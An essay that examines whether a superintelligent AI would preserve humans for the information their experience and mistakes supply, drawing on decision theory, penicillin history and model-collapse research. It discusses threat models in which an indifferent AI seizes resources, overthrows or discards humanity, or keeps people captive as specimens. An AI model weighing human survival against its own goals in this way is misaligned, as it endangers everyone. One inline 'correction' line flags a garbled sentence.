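# Would advanced AI value human experience and learn from human mistakes?

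## The claim and the four things it has to show

The preservation argument is that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would keep humans because they supply something it wants and cannot get more easily elsewhere. "Wants" here means only that the system's choices aim at something, whether or not it feels anything. The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One version concerns a software-only intelligence, an AI that runs as programs and has no body, though it may direct machines or people. On this view, such a system would have a use for creatures that live in the physical world, try things there and get many of them wrong.

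The claim matters because much of the worry about superintelligence does not depend on hostility. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks) and the proposals for dealing with them. They argue that indifference to human survival could be enough to cause extinction. Following Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, they reason that extra resources help with nearly any goal, so nearly any capable system will tend to acquire them without regard for anyone's safety. They add that human values are complicated and very hard to write into a machine.

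If the preservation argument worked, humanity would survive even if an AI's builders failed to give it human values, as long as they had given it some goal that people happen to serve. The argument, if sound, should therefore lower anyone's estimate of the danger from an AI that does not care about people. If it is unsound, people who believe it would become less cautious without good reason.

### The argument at its strongest

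Some eight billion people raise children, mend roofs, open restaurants and try to persuade their neighbours in a world that nobody has fully modelled. No two of them are in quite the same situation, and whatever they try has a result. Much of it goes wrong, and the errors are the informative results because they show where events differed from what somebody expected. A farmer who sows a week early because the soil is warm enough by the handbook's standard, and loses the crop, has learned something about that field that wasn't in the handbook. If an AI's own model would have made the same prediction, the AI has also learned something that it could not have worked out by thinking harder about what it already knew.

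A software-only intelligence could hold every record ever made of human life and still depend on people for new cases. If it destroyed humanity, there would be no new cases, and it could not easily get more if it later discovered that they were valuable.

In *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan argues for much the same conclusion from information theory. He begins with the point that any model of humanity, like a map, is smaller and simpler than what it represents. He then turns to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros in a row have a very short program, but he suggests that a human life may have no description shorter than itself. He also thinks that human society is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run, step by step. He illustrates this with the physicist Michael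 Berry's billiards example, in which predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the fifty-sixth requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

Dekan concedes that a coarse model would do for routine purposes, but he worries about the rest. An AI might forecast the world economy fairly well until some small invention or change of custom threw the forecast off, and in complex systems the rare events are often the ones that matter. This seems the stronger half of his case, since it assumes only that models miss things.

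(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "This is the better half of his case, since it needs only the modest claim that models miss things.")

### Two meanings of experience, and two kinds of value

The argument has to separate two meanings of "experience". One is felt experience, or phenomenal consciousness, such as what it is like to feel pain or see red. The other is accumulated know-how, such as a midwife has after a thousand births. The argument from mistakes concerns know-how. An AI could study what people try and how it turns out while ignoring their inner lives, or doubting that they have any. An AI might instead be interested in felt experience, but human mistakes would have little to do with that interest. Someone who argues that a program must need people to teach it about the world because it has never felt rain has switched from one meaning to the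 other. They would still need to show that the feeling provides information that measurements and behaviour do not.

A thing can also have final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, or instrumental value, meaning it is valuable as a means to some other goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a similar division in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humans would last alongside a superintelligence only if we stayed useful to it or it cared about us in particular.

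The preservation argument takes the first route, because even an AI that values knowledge for its own sake would value people as a means to that knowledge. A means can be replaced by something else that serves the same end. Someone who keeps an old horse only to get to market may give it up after buying a car, while someone who loves the horse will keep it.

### Four premises

For the argument to succeed, four things have to be true together:

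1. The AI has a goal that people serve.
2. Nothing cheaper serves that goal as well.
3. The benefit of keeping people exceeds the cost.
4. Serving the goal requires living, free people, and for long enough to matter.

The working horse shows how the first premise can hold while the other three fail. British farmers in 1900 used horses to plough their fields, and horses could still plough just as well after the tractor came. But the tractor did the job for less, so the second premise failed. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark explains that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements, so the third premise failed too. The fourth had never held, because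 horses did not need to be free to plough.

For an AI, the first premise requires a goal that makes facts about people, or facts that people discover, worth more than other facts, and it is easy to grant this too quickly. Dekan assumes at the outset that a superintelligence would want to maximise its knowledge. One reader objected that the same reasoning would have it computing digits of pi for ever, and using people's atoms to do it. Dekan answered that a superintelligence must value learning about things of increasing complexity, and would therefore prefer people to pi. But being intelligent doesn't require it to value complexity, and complexity is a poor measure of interest. A long run of coin tosses is complex in the sense that it has no short description, but there is very little to learn from it.

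The second and third premises interact, as some invented figures show. Suppose an AI gains 100 from watching people and loses 10 by doing so. The third premise looks safe. But suppose simulations would supply 95 of that 100 for a loss of 5. Once the simulations are running, watching people adds only 5 and still loses the AI 10, so it does better without them. The loss should therefore be weighed against what people add beyond the best substitutes, which may be far less than what they supply when there are none. The loss includes food and land, whatever else the AI could have done with the same matter and energy, and the risk that people will interfere with its plans.

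The fourth premise separates survival from a life worth having. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the hen. Humanity has no more efficient way of getting eggs, and so hens exist in great numbers, many of them in miserable conditions because those are the cheapest. An interest in the human past might not even require living people. An AI could keep preserved brains, or a file recording how our atoms used to be arranged, as the same authors note in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*

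Unlike an argument from eggs, the argument from mistakes gives an AI a reason to allow people some freedom. Captivity shapes the mistakes captives make, so an AI that wants to know what happens when people pursue their own purposes in circumstances nobody arranged has to leave them some room to do so. This is hardly a reason to protect their welfare, since people also make instructive mistakes in famines and wars. It also doesn't settle how long the AI's interest would last. Another of Dekan's readers suggested that an AI might need real people only until it had successfully calibrated its simulations.

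All four premises have to hold for the same goal at the same time. Showing that people are irreplaceable as workers this decade and interesting as specimens in the next century does not establish one lasting reason.

### From Butler to the present debate

The idea that machines will need us is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. If mankind died out, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without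 animals, or worse.

Butler expected machines to depend on humans until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought remote but possible, since human inventors had every interest in bringing it about. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. His comforting comparison with horses has aged badly, because machines were replacing Britain's horses within about sixty years.

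In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was then preparing the survey, asked readers of the online forum LessWrong for more arguments of this kind. His category "They Will Need Us" contained almost nothing beyond Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds are not machines. Sotala wanted arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something irreplaceable, and he set aside the claim that AIs would gain by trading with us.

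Few turned up. One reader pointed out that Lucas's reasoning, even if correct, would show that machines cannot equal us, not that they need us. Others suggested that a superintelligence would study its own origins to understand aliens it might meet, or would respect its makers. Another suggestion, credited to the novelist Vernor Vinge, was that it would keep people as a backup who could rebuild the machines after a collapse. Someone else remarked that machines could need us and the outcome could still be bad.

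The shortage is evidence about the literature of the time, because the draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, set out to survey all the major proposals. The version that Sotala and Yampolskiy published has no heading for the claim that machines will need us. It mentions Butler for his war on the machines. The reasons it records for doing nothing are that AGI is far off, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter.

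Alexei Turchin, who helped with the survey, later wrote a list of reasons to spare humanity, addressed to a future AI, and estimated how little the AI would give up by doing so. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares then brought the question to a much wider public. They respond directly to the claim that we would be useful in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, where they argue that we would have to be the best way to satisfy some preference the AI has, and that for almost any preference we are not.

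*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists critiques of the book by Joe Carlsmith, by Will MacAskill, and by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The preservation argument assumes a later stage, when an AI no longer needs our consent, and is about whether that AI could do as well without us.

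## What can be learned from other people's mistakes

A mistake can surprise the person who makes it without teaching an onlooker anything. A man who locks himself out of his flat didn't expect to, but everyone else already knew that this happens. For human mistakes to be useful to an AI, some of them must surprise it in a way that helps with something it is trying to do. Decision theory offers a way to measure how much such a surprise is worth.

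### When an error carries information

The value of information is the result an agent expects if it learns something before choosing, minus the result it expects if it chooses without learning it. The engineer Ronald Howard explained this method in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He asked how much a company should pay a perfectly reliable clairvoyant for help. He was objecting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper count as equally informative if they are equally likely. The same objection applies to Dekan's appeal to complexity.

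Suppose an AI has to choose between two designs for a dam. Design A is worth 100 if it is sound and −300 if it isn't, and the AI estimates a 0.8 chance that it is sound. Design B is certain to be worth 40. Without more information, A is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so the AI should build B.

Now suppose somebody else builds A first, and the AI can see whether the dam stands. The dam will stand four times in five, and the AI can then copy it and gain 100. It will collapse one time in five, and the AI will then build B and gain 40. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, so watching is worth up to 88 − 40 = 48.

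All of that 48 comes from the chance that A stands, because if A collapses, the AI builds B, as it would have anyway. Seeing A collapse helps only if the AI would otherwise have built A. Suppose B were worth only 10. Then A would look better without a trial, and one time in five the AI would see a collapse and build B instead, gaining 10 rather than losing 300. The trial would be worth 0.2 × 310 = 62.

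Other people's failures help an agent that would otherwise fail in the same way, and a superintelligence that plans better than people do will be in that position less often. It would gain more from cases where people try something it thought unwise and turn out to be right. Because these cases are successes, they do little to support an argument based on human mistakes, but the AI could still learn from them that people who do not share its judgment are sometimes right.

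Repetition reduces the value further. After one clear collapse, the AI knows that design A is unsound, and a second collapse of the same design teaches it nothing more, however much damage the water does. Much human error is repetitive in this way. Year after year, people misread labels, forget to save their work and lend money to relatives who don't repay it. An AI might want to know how often people make these mistakes, but it would soon have a good enough estimate.

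Real trials are also harder to interpret than this one. A dam may collapse because the design was bad or because the contractor stole the cement. If the outcome matches the truth about the design nine times in ten, watching is worth 36.4 instead of 48. At seven times in ten it is worth 13.2, and below about 59 times in a hundred it is worth nothing, because the evidence is too weak to change the AI's choice to build B.

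Plantae's *The Role of Failure in Science*, written for plant researchers, also distinguishes experiments that fail because somebody followed a poor procedure, which experience could have prevented, from those that work perfectly and show that the hypothesis was wrong. The second kind helps researchers ask a better question. In *What is intelligent failure?*, Sankaranarayanan reports a further condition from Amy Edmondson, who studies failure in organisations: the stakes should be low enough that failing does little harm. That is good advice for the person taking the risk, but an onlooker who bears none of the harm doesn't have this reason to prefer small failures.

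These figures also hold only if a loss of 300 is exactly three times as bad as a gain of 100 is good. For risk-averse agents, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the most the agent should pay for the information. The figures would be different for such an agent, but it would still gain nothing from a signal that could not change its choice.

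### Mistakes as exploration

An agent that always picks the option that looks best can stay wrong indefinitely. In the first version of the example, it keeps building B and never discovers whether A is sound, though there is a four in five chance that it is. Someone who misreads the plans and builds A does find out. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, and a mistake can provide the same kind of information by accident.

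In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave a general account of this, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". A thinker produces variations on an idea without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) reviews six decades of argument about the theory, having been its main advocate for much of that time. He concedes that he had wrongly equated "blind" with "random". Campbell never required randomness, and later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified". For example, someone who tests chemicals in alphabetical order isn't choosing at random, but still has no idea beforehand which one will work.

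Simonton now scores how creative an idea is to the person who has it as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it proves to be, and v is how far the person already knew it would be useful. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. If v is 1, the score is zero, because the person already knew the idea was useful and learns nothing by trying it. A careful planner favours ideas with a high v, but an accident can lead to ideas the planner would never have considered. Because p and v depend on one person's state of mind, a discovery that astonished its human author could be obvious to an AI.

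Some critics reject the idea that creative work consists of producing variants and picking the best. Gabora (2013) argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next. If so, an observer who had only a list of someone's failures would miss much of what there was to learn, since part of the lesson would be how each attempt changed what the person was aiming at.

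A defender of Campbell might reply that even skilful, well-directed work depends on blind trials that somebody made earlier. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that draws on Campbell's later writing, takes this view of all knowledge. If so, an AI that learned from human writing owes much of its skill to errors people made long ago, though this does not by itself give the AI any reason to want new errors.

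A good planner doesn't have to wait for accidents either. Suppose the AI has two dams to build, one after the other. If it uses design B for both, it gets 80. If it tries design A first, it expects 20 from that dam and 88 from the next, for a total of 108. An agent that understands the value of information will sometimes deliberately make a choice that looks like a mistake. Accidents can add something only when they involve an option the planner had not thought of, or had dismissed so firmly that testing it did not seem worthwhile.

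### The case of penicillin

Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin is the standard example of a useful accident, and it appears often in essays that treat error as humanity's special contribution. In *AI Can't Fuck it Up!*, marcopeg argues that the power of human nature is to make random mistakes and recognise the value in what comes of them. The essay's examples include penicillin, X-rays, vulcanised rubber and the Slinky. marcopeg reports asking ChatGPT whether an AI could have invented penicillin, and it said no because the work requires a laboratory. But that answer is about access to equipment, and it gives no reason to think that an AI with a laboratory would not have useful accidents.

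Erik Larson makes a more careful case in Mind Matters' *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail*. He argues that language models look for the statistically expected answer, while Fleming drew a conclusion from something nobody expected. He thinks people get such chances because they are always interacting with their surroundings. This objection is reasonable for a program that only answers questions from fixed training data, but much weaker for one that runs experiments and learns from the results. Fast Company Middle East also cites Fleming in calling human fallibility an asset. The Marginalian (2023) recommends a much earlier defense of error, the physician Lewis Thomas's essay "To Err Is Human", from his 1979 collection *The Medusa and the Snail*.

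In the usual story, Fleming went on holiday in the summer of 1928 and left plates of staphylococcus bacteria on his bench at St Mary's Hospital in London. A mould spore blew in through the window and landed on one of the plates. When he came back, he saw that the bacteria around the mould had died.

Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth* (2025), compares this story with the surviving evidence and finds several problems. Fleming rarely, if ever, opened the laboratory window. He dated his find to 3 September, but his first notebook entry about the mould is from 30 October, and it describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first and added bacteria afterwards. The bigger problem is that penicillin prevents bacteria from maintaining their cell walls as they grow, so it does almost nothing to a colony that has finished growing. Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over grown colonies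 in 1944 and saw no change, and W. D. Foster got the same result in 1965 when he dropped penicillin crystals onto colonies.

Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department, found a way to reproduce the plate. The mould and the bacteria had to reach the plate at about the same time, the plate had to stay out of the incubator, and the room had to stay below 20°C for four or five days so that the mould could grow ahead of the bacteria. Hare found from weather records that a heatwave had ended on 28 July 1928 and a cold spell had followed while Fleming was away.

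Robert Root-Bernstein offers a less extraordinary explanation. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down some bacteria, and his team spent years looking for it in tears from dozens of species, fish and bird eggs, snail slime, vegetables and flowers. In this account, the mould was one more sample to test, and Fleming was surprised when it stopped bacteria that lysozyme does not harm. Neither Hare nor Root-Bernstein claimed to have proved his version. Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's because Hare's needs so much luck, which seems fair given the evidence Blake presents.

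Which account is right affects the argument about AI. If Hare was right, penicillin came from a combination of conditions that no bacteriologist would have arranged, so it is a good example of an accident leading to something a planner would not have found. If Root-Bernstein was right, Fleming was testing everything he could find and came across something close to what he was looking for. An AI with a well-equipped laboratory could work the same way, and probably test far more samples.

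On either account, the accident was followed by much more work. Hare recalled that he and his colleagues glanced at the plate and forgot about it. The Conversation's *Myth about how science progresses is built on a misreading* recounts how Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later isolated the drug at Oxford and American companies helped supply it for wounded soldiers. In *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002) compare the version children learn, in which Fleming is the hero who guides the others, to a folk-tale quest. Campbell's account requires both variation and retention, and here retention took years of deliberate work.

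This history also casts doubt on people's ability to tell which odd results matter. Fleming's expert colleagues did not recognize the value of penicillin, though an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review claims that humans can tell valuable innovations from irrational projects in a way that a neural network cannot. Lists of happy accidents also mislead because they leave out the accidents that only caused damage. Even Farnam Street (2012), in a piece praising error, quotes the writer Steven Johnson's admission that most genetic copying errors are disastrous or have no effect.

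### What eight billion people add

If useful accidents are rare, having many people try things should help. But people tend to make similar mistakes, because they have similar bodies and brains, learn from the same books and follow the same fashions.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how shared errors reduce the information in a sample. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors on a question. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Then n people provide as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) people whose errors are unrelated. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but it does not cancel the part of an error that everyone shares, however many people are added.

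With eight billion people and r = 0.01, the formula gives about 100 independent observations. A thousand people provide 91 of these and ten thousand provide 99, so everyone else adds only about one more. The value of 0.01 is an assumption, but a modest one for people who share a planet and increasingly an internet. On any single question of this kind, an AI would have a reason to keep ten thousand people but hardly any to keep more.

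Variety among people would raise the number of independent observations. Suppose humanity consisted of a hundred equally large communities, with a correlation of 0.01 within each and none between them. Each community would supply about 100 independent observations, for a total of about 10,000. An AI that understood this would care more about losing a community with a distinctive way of life than about losing the same number of people from a large, uniform population.

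The best reply to the calculation is that it covers one question at a time, and people are wrong about a great many questions. One person misjudges a frost, another misprices a house, and a third designs an unusable chair. A hundred independent observations on each of a million questions would be a large body of evidence, and ten thousand people would never address most of those questions.

Answers to different questions can also be worth more together than separately. In Howard's paper, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid, and its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs in advance would add 1/96, learning its rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96, and learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two. An AI that watched people do many things might gain in the same way, though the example doesn't show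 that the extra gain would be large.

Besides, the correlation formula is about averages, and an AI might be looking for one rare success, in which case the number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of discovering something valuable in a given year. Eight billion people would then make about eight such discoveries a year, while ten thousand people would make one every hundred thousand years. But a constant chance of success for each attempt is a strong assumption. Simonton once proposed a similar rule for individual creators, that their successes rise in proportion to their output, and he acknowledges that later studies have challenged it.

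Most of the mistakes people make, though, are about their own affairs, such as whether to take a job or whether the neighbours will mind the noise. An AI with no interest in human affairs would have no use for the answers to such questions.

### An AI can make its own mistakes

The main objection to the argument from mistakes is that an AI does not need people to make mistakes for it to learn from. Programs that learn by trial and error, including those that play games against themselves, already learn from their own mistakes. An AI could also add random changes to its plans to find options that its own judgment would have excluded. This takes little understanding, as biology shows. Monokai's *A Most Comfortable Dead End* (2026) describes white blood cells that copy antibody genes with errors at about a million times the normal rate. Nearly all the results are useless, and the immune system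 keeps those that fit.

An AI could then learn more by choosing its mistakes than by making them accidentally. It could start with the trials that were most informative for their cost, change one thing at a time, and run many versions at once. Other people's experience would be worth no more to it than the cost of a test that taught it the same thing. If testing dam A on a small model cost 5, the AI could get the same 88 on its own, or 83 after subtracting the cost of the test. Watching somebody else build the dam would then be worth at most 5 to it, instead of 48.

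An advanced AI would also have better records. People seldom write down what they were trying to do before it went wrong, or what else was happening at the time. When Hare began investigating Fleming's plate in 1964, he had to work out the room's temperature from old weather reports, and he could establish only what could have happened. An automated laboratory would have had a thermometer reading for him to check.

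A program that varies its plans at random is still limited to the things it knows how to vary. If room temperature is not on its list, it will never try changing it. People who forget the incubator or leave a door open change conditions that nobody had thought of as part of the experiment. But machines working in the physical world would also break down, leak and contaminate things, so an AI would still have plenty of accidents, though it might miss those peculiar to human life.

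Observing people keeps an advantage mostly where the AI's own trials would be slow or dangerous. An orchard takes years to bear fruit, and planting a thousand orchards at once doesn't make any of them bear sooner. The same is true of a childhood, or the effects of a diet over a lifetime. People who started forty years ago are about to produce results that an AI starting today would have to wait forty years to get. If the AI needs the answer soon, this is a reason to leave those people alone for a while, though the reason weakens as the AI's own trials mature.

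Some trials could ruin whoever makes them. The calculation with two dams assumed that the AI would survive a collapse and be able to build again. If a failure would destroy it, the AI can't learn by failing, and it has good reason to let others go first. This protects the AI only if the damage stays with the people who take the risk. A new diet that harms people wouldn't harm software, but a badly designed power grid could harm the AI along with everyone else. And an AI that wanted others to go first might use expendable machines, unless the trial required people.

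Trials of whole societies require people, and an AI would find it hard to replace them. Nobody can test a constitution or a banking system in a laboratory, and there are few separate societies to compare, most of which have copied from one another. The AI might still want to interfere, since an experimenter learns more by assigning different laws to different countries than by waiting to see what each country chooses. This use for people is also somewhat circular, because knowing how human societies go wrong helps an AI that has to deal with them. If it had got rid of them, it would need that knowledge only if it expected to meet or create something similar.

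## Whether AI systems still need human data to improve

Language models start by imitating people. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and the models learn grammar, facts and considerable skill from this. The second premise of the preservation argument is that nothing requiring fewer resources serves the AI's goal as well. That premise would have some support if AI systems could improve only while people kept supplying such text. But most of the text already exists and would remain after the people who wrote it were gone.

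### The stock and the flow

People have already recorded a large amount of data, including books, court judgments and computer code, and it can be copied for the price of storage. An AI that destroyed humanity would still have this data but would get no more from living people. The argument that AI would preserve humanity for its data therefore needs evidence that AI depends on new human data. For example, a program that learned to translate Portuguese contracts from existing bilingual ones would still be able to translate them if people stopped writing bilingual contracts.

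New human data can supply more examples of a familiar kind or show that something has changed, such as a law or the meaning of a word. It can also contain judgments about new things, including the AI's own latest work. For example, a doctor's opinion of a diagnosis that a model produced this morning can't be found in older data. Once the doctor has given that opinion, it becomes part of the existing data, and the AI doesn't need to ask about the same case again.

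### Model collapse

One reason to think AI needs fresh human data is model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that starts with a model trained on human data. That model generates a synthetic dataset, meaning training data produced by an AI system. A second model learns from this dataset and generates another for a third model, and so on. In the version they analysed mathematically, each model learns only from the previous model's output.

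When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns a certain rare disease, and each model generates a thousand sentences at random, in the same proportions as its training data. The chance that the first synthetic dataset contains nothing about the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, so neither it nor its successors ever mention the disease. If the disease turns up two or three times, it is more likely to survive the next round, but it could still vanish by chance in any later one. After ten rounds, the chance that it has vanished is about 84 per cent.

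Statisticians call the rare cases in a distribution its tails. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of the tails early collapse, and they call it late collapse when the output has little variety left and little resemblance to the original data. They prove that in this simple setting every item must eventually be the same, because no later round can restore what an earlier one dropped. Similarly, if someone fits a bell curve to people's heights, draws a sample from the curve, fits a new curve to that sample and keeps going, the spread eventually shrinks to nothing. Random sampling is enough to cause this. Real models add further errors, because they may be unable to represent some pattern or training may not find the best fit.

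The researchers tested language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on their predecessors' output, perplexity rose again by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

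The decline was much smaller when the researchers put a random tenth of the original articles back into each generation's training data. But this training also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain all of the difference.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must preserve the original data and keep collecting new data that language models did not generate. Their experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because they put back a tenth of the original text but never added new human writing. The second recommendation is also broader than the preservation argument needs, because even a new thermometer reading is data that no language model generated.

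### Keeping the original data

Replacing each dataset with the next is unrealistic, because old web pages usually stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation learns from the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Replacement still did worse when they enlarged the synthetic dataset to match the size of the accumulated one, so the amount of data alone does not explain the result.

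GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic. A fixed reference collection protected the later models, and it apparently didn't matter that no human had written it.

The pattern was similar for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Accumulating data slowed the decline of a model that generates faces but didn't stop it. Later generations of that model kept broad features of the faces but lost details such as glasses.

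Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out what happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The first model estimates the weights from T noisy observations. It then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If there are d inputs and the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected error is

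E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Under replacement, every round adds its own noise to what the model has already inherited, and after n rounds the error is n × E. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they arrive, so their noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much. Errors count as squares, so round i adds E/i², and after n rounds the total is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

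That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many rounds are added. The paper also considers an intermediate case where developers discard the old data but generate more synthetic data each round. In that case, the error added in round i shrinks only as 1/i, so the total grows without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Each dataset replaces the last | Replaced, but with more synthetic data each round | Original and all later data kept |
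|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

After a hundred rounds of accumulation, the original observations are only 1 per cent of the data, and nobody has collected any new ones. In this setting, those original observations are enough to prevent collapse. But the error never falls below that of the first model, so accumulation stops later models from getting much worse without making them better.

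The mathematics also assumes that what is being learned stays the same. If the weights changed between rounds, the old observations would be misleading, and someone or something would have to take new ones. Even a perfect archive of human life would go out of date in the same way, though this would matter only to an AI that still dealt with people.

### What later studies add

Research since then has made both results look less general. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data does not solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to a literature survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

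This result and the accumulation result can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and compares the results with training on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add synthetic examples to the real ones and test whether the error grows without limit. A model's error can stay bounded and still be higher than if the model had trained only on real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports for models that accumulate synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had warned that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different problems.

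How much real data a developer must keep depends on the assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. It finds that, under standard conditions and with enough samples in each round, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those conditions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more cautious and emphasises a study in which stability required a high enough share of real data.

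*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that regularly adding new real data prevents model collapse. This is the best support in this literature for the view that models need a continuing supply of human data. But keeping existing real data can also be enough to prevent collapse, so the finding does not show that models need living people to supply more.

The harm from synthetic data may also be uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model (training it further after pretraining) on accumulated synthetic data improved the mathematical skills it already had and weakened those it had barely learned. The paper's remedy is to find the weak skills and design new synthetic data for them. If this works well, a developer could repair some of the loss without asking people for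 more examples.

The models in these loops learn from their own output without any test of whether it is right, so a false sentence counts for as much as a true one. This limits what the loops can show about advanced AI, because a system that can check its work gets information from outside itself, even if no person is involved.

### Learning without human examples

In the 1990s, a program learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to rival the best human players. Early versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by imitating 100,000 games between strong amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a 2017 paper by David Silver and colleagues at the company DeepMind, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was given the rules but no human games. It started with random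 moves, and within a few days and about five million games against itself, it was playing better than any human. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The program used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win, and a search procedure to look ahead. Because of the search, the moves it played were usually better than the network's first suggestions. Training then adjusted the network to predict those better moves and the winner of each game. The network learned which positions to avoid from the positions of the losing side.

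Go suited this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games quickly. No comparable rules determine whether a constitution or a cancer drug works. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass people without studying them, but it does not show that the same method works everywhere.

Language models have been trained with a similar method on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and computing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns by trial and error from a score, which comes from comparing its answer with a known one or from running its code. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method to train its R1-Zero model. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that reasoning ability depends less on large-scale human annotation than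 on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

### How a model learns from its own failures

DeepSeek's method has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the average, is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in the failed ones.

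If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore gets its most useful failures from problems it can sometimes solve. Someone else's mistake on a much easier or much harder problem would be of little use to it.

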